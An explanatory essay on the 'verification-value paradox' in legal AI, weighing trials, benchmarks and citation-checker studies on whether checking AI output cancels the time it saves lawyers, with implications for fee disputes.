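The "verification-value paradox" that the lawyer Michael Berman linked to the Flux Drive ruling comes from Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland. The legal news site Above the Law quotes his definition of net value as the efficiency gain minus the verification cost. The gain includes savings in time, salaries and other firm resources. The verification cost is the cost of checking the output by hand for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

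The paradox is a prediction about how those two amounts move together. The argument, which Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, summarizes for general readers, has four premises:

1. AI models do not understand whether a statement is true, so they make mistakes.
2. The tools are opaque. The user sees a question and an answer but not how the tool got from one to the other.
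3. Lawyers must be honest and must not mislead the court, so they have to verify exhaustively anything an AI model produces.
4. The more people trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients, and the more important verification becomes.

He concludes that any gain in efficiency from AI will bring a matching increase in the work of checking its output, which often leaves AI with negligible value for research, drafting and document review. He calls this a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

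Practitioners disagree about how far the argument goes. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that the paper has no new, robust empirical evidence and amounts to saying that AI sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. Leigh Vickery of the legal services company Level Legal is more sympathetic. In Law Journal Newsletters (2026), she says the problem lies in core legal work, where checking takes a lot of work, and that low-stakes tasks need little checking.

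The premise about mistakes holds up well, although the evidence Yuvaraj gives for it is getting old. He cites a finding by Magesh and colleagues, who tested tools made for law firms, such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, in 2024 and found that they hallucinated, or produced false information, 17 to 33 percent of the time. Whether the premise about opacity holds depends on the product. A lawyer may not know why a tool chose a passage, but if the tool links to the passage, the lawyer can read it and judge whether it supports the point.

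The argument is weakest in moving from trust to cost. Checking can become more important without taking more time. Suppose a better tool cuts prompting and revising in the 30-case brief from 6 hours to 3. The checking still takes 8.5 hours, so the lawyer saves 3 more hours. Most of that checking isn't extra work created by AI, since the lawyer would also have read the cases when working by hand.

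For the paradox to hold here, checking would have to take about 3 hours longer. That could happen, because Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations into each document and draw on lesser-known cases that are harder to verify. If the better tool produced a brief with 40 citations instead of 30, checking the additional ten would take 2.8 hours and use up nearly all of the new saving. But the lawyer could avoid this by deleting the citations the argument didn't need. Checking time grows with the amount of material the lawyer keeps, which may or may not grow with the time saved.

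### What experiments have measured

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal analysis, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They had law students do realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, timed each task, and graded the results without knowing who had used AI. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

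Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. OpenAI's o1-preview model reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal research product, bases its answers on legal sources. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), a law school magazine, the researchers asked 127 students to complete six tasks, such as writing an email to a client, drafting a contract or memo, and analyzing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in a random arrangement.

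The tools significantly raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50 to 130 percent. If the quality of the work had stayed the same, those gains would mean 33 to 57 percent less time. But quality also improved, so some of the gain may have come from better work rather than less time.

In both trials, the students' time included any checking they chose to do, but they had less reason to check than a lawyer about to sign a brief, because no judge would sanction them for a false citation. The trials may therefore overstate how much time a law firm would save. The overstatement is probably smaller for Vincent AI, since students who used it produced no more hallucinations than those who worked without AI.

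Schwarcz also worked on a 2026 trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students that tested whether using AI early in a task weakens a person's later understanding of the law. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, it did not, and AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent. That figure measures performance rather than hours, so it is of little use in estimating how long a task should take.

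The clearest evidence on checking comes from an experiment in which checking was the task. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must confirm that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for this job with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant assessed whether a debt collection case met each requirement and highlighted the quotes or tables it had relied on in the original files.

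The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. The measured time included checking, because it covered reading the assistant's recommendations, looking at the evidence and making their own decisions. Students with the assistant were 25.9 percent faster, which saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half for a case with seven requirements. They were also 6 percent more accurate. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

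That is direct evidence against the claim that checking must cancel the saving. The task suited AI, though. The answers were in files averaging about 55 pages, and the software confirmed that each quote appeared in the original before showing it, so students never had to hunt for a source that didn't exist. The savings were largest, at around 30 percent, where students would otherwise have searched many pages for a fact. For checking who had owned the debt, which took more reasoning, the saving was 18 percent and not statistically significant. The students' times also leave out the work of building the assistant and adapting it to each requirement. A law firm writing one motion can't spread that work over many cases, as a court with 30,000 such cases a year can.

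An earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues describe also suggests that AI helps most when it leads people to the source. In 2024, Nielsen and colleagues tested a commercial legal AI model with 206 law students reading complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the students' time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time. A reader can judge a highlighted passage immediately but has to go back to the document to check a summary.

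There is much less evidence from practicing lawyers. Worledge and colleagues mention a 2025 test in which four software lawyers used a specially trained model to check the licenses on datasets. They saved substantial time, but the test didn't measure how their accuracy changed. The law firm Ashurst ran its own experiment with generative AI from November 2023 to March 2024, which looked at time saved, accuracy and quality, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*. Halving the drafting time shortens the whole job by less than half. If a lawyer drafts for 4 hours and checks for 4, cutting the drafting to 2 hours reduces the total by only a quarter. No randomized trial from 2026 appears to have timed practicing lawyers doing research or drafting with current tools and checking their work to the standard a court requires.

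### How accurate legal AI is now

A lawyer checking AI's work has to look for more than false citations. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could complete a piece of legal research from start to finish. Fifteen practicing lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions, and the agents could search the web and case law before answering. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every element the lawyers considered necessary and its sources passed a check.

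The best of the 13 models in that study, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9 percent of the questions. It earned 85.4 percent of the available points, so its typical answer was mostly right but missing something necessary. As of November 5, the ranking on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) page listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 55.77 percent, with three other models just behind. Newer models don't always do better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42 percent, below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.08 percent.

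Only 4.3 percent of the attempts in the original study failed only because of their sources. Far more left out part of the answer, such as a controlling statute or an exception to a rule. Checking every citation won't reveal such omissions, so the lawyer must already know the field or repeat some of the research. This is the best support for Yuvaraj's argument, and it applies most to difficult questions. Every model did worse when it had to reconcile several authorities or resolve a conflict between them. Across all 91 models in the November ranking, the average score was 48.8 percent in health law, 31.1 percent in civil litigation and 15.9 percent in family law.

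Lawyers working by hand also miss things, so AI should be compared with them rather than with perfection. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* summarizes an earlier Vals AI study in which ChatGPT and three legal research products matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy. A firm that would have filed a junior lawyer's memo after a light review may not need to spend longer checking an equally accurate AI memo. But a partner usually knows which mistakes a particular junior tends to make, and may not know this about a new model.

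*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes this lack of knowledge as the real source of the paradox. Formal Opinion 512 allows a lawyer to check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. Without such testing, a lawyer must verify everything or take a significant risk. A firm could test its tool on past matters and concentrate its checking where the tool often failed. It would have to repeat the test regularly, though, because AI companies keep changing their models, sometimes without renaming them.

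### Whether software can do the checking

Liu and colleagues also tested automatic citation checkers. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added some AI-written summaries of holdings, and asked several models to find the mistakes using legal databases and web searches. GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8 percent of the errors, and 76.1 percent of the passages it flagged were wrong.

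If a set of documents contained 100 errors, GPT-5 would find 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20. A lawyer who looked only at the flagged passages would miss 16 errors with GPT-5 or 37 with Claude Code. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary filings, because the researchers put errors into half of their brief excerpts.

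A checker also saves less time than its accuracy might suggest. Of the 8.5 hours spent checking the 30-case brief, confirming that the cases exist takes 1 hour and reading them takes the other 7.5. GPT-5 caught 83.2 percent of the passages that misstated what a case had decided, the kind of error that reading is meant to find. A lawyer who relied on it instead of reading the cases would leave about one such error in six for the opponent or the judge to discover. The checker is more useful as a second look after the lawyer has read the cases. In the experiment, it found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in briefs from before 2022.

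GPT-5 found only 52.8 percent of wrong page references, partly because the free databases often lack official page numbers. A firm that connected a checker to a commercial database could probably catch more of these errors.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which a language model drafts an answer and a formal verifier rejects anything it can't prove. This works well in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a proof. It could also suit legal questions with definite answers, such as whether a deadline has passed. But competent lawyers can read the same precedents and disagree about whether a loan to a Colorado resident gives a Colorado court power over the lender.

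### From an average to one firm's hours

The 25.9 percent saving in the default judgment trial wouldn't by itself justify a paying party's request to strike the same share of the other side's research hours. Suppose the firm billed 10 hours. If its lawyers had used AI, those hours would already reflect any time it saved. If they had worked without it, the trial wouldn't show that they should have taken 7.4 hours, because the saving within that one task ranged from 7 percent for one requirement to 34 percent for another, or 0.7 to 3.4 hours on a 10-hour bill. The participants were also students looking for facts in debt files, not lawyers researching personal jurisdiction.

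A firm can't rely on an average either. Yuvaraj's argument is a reason AI-assisted research might take as long as research by hand, but it doesn't show that a particular firm's lawyers spent their hours checking AI output.

The date of the work also matters, because a judge has to ask what a competent lawyer could have done with the tools available at the time. The Rong defendants moved to dismiss soon after Flux Drive sued in 2024. The trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI is better evidence for that motion than a ranking of models from November 2026, even though both tools are now out of date. Newer tools would be the right comparison for the 2026 work on the supplemental fee request.

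A more useful experiment would give several experienced lawyers the same research question and the tool the firm had used, and require them to check their work as if they were filing it. The range of their times would matter more than the average. If they took 5 to 9 hours and averaged 7, an entry for 8 hours would be unremarkable even though it is above the average, but an entry for 20 hours would need an explanation.
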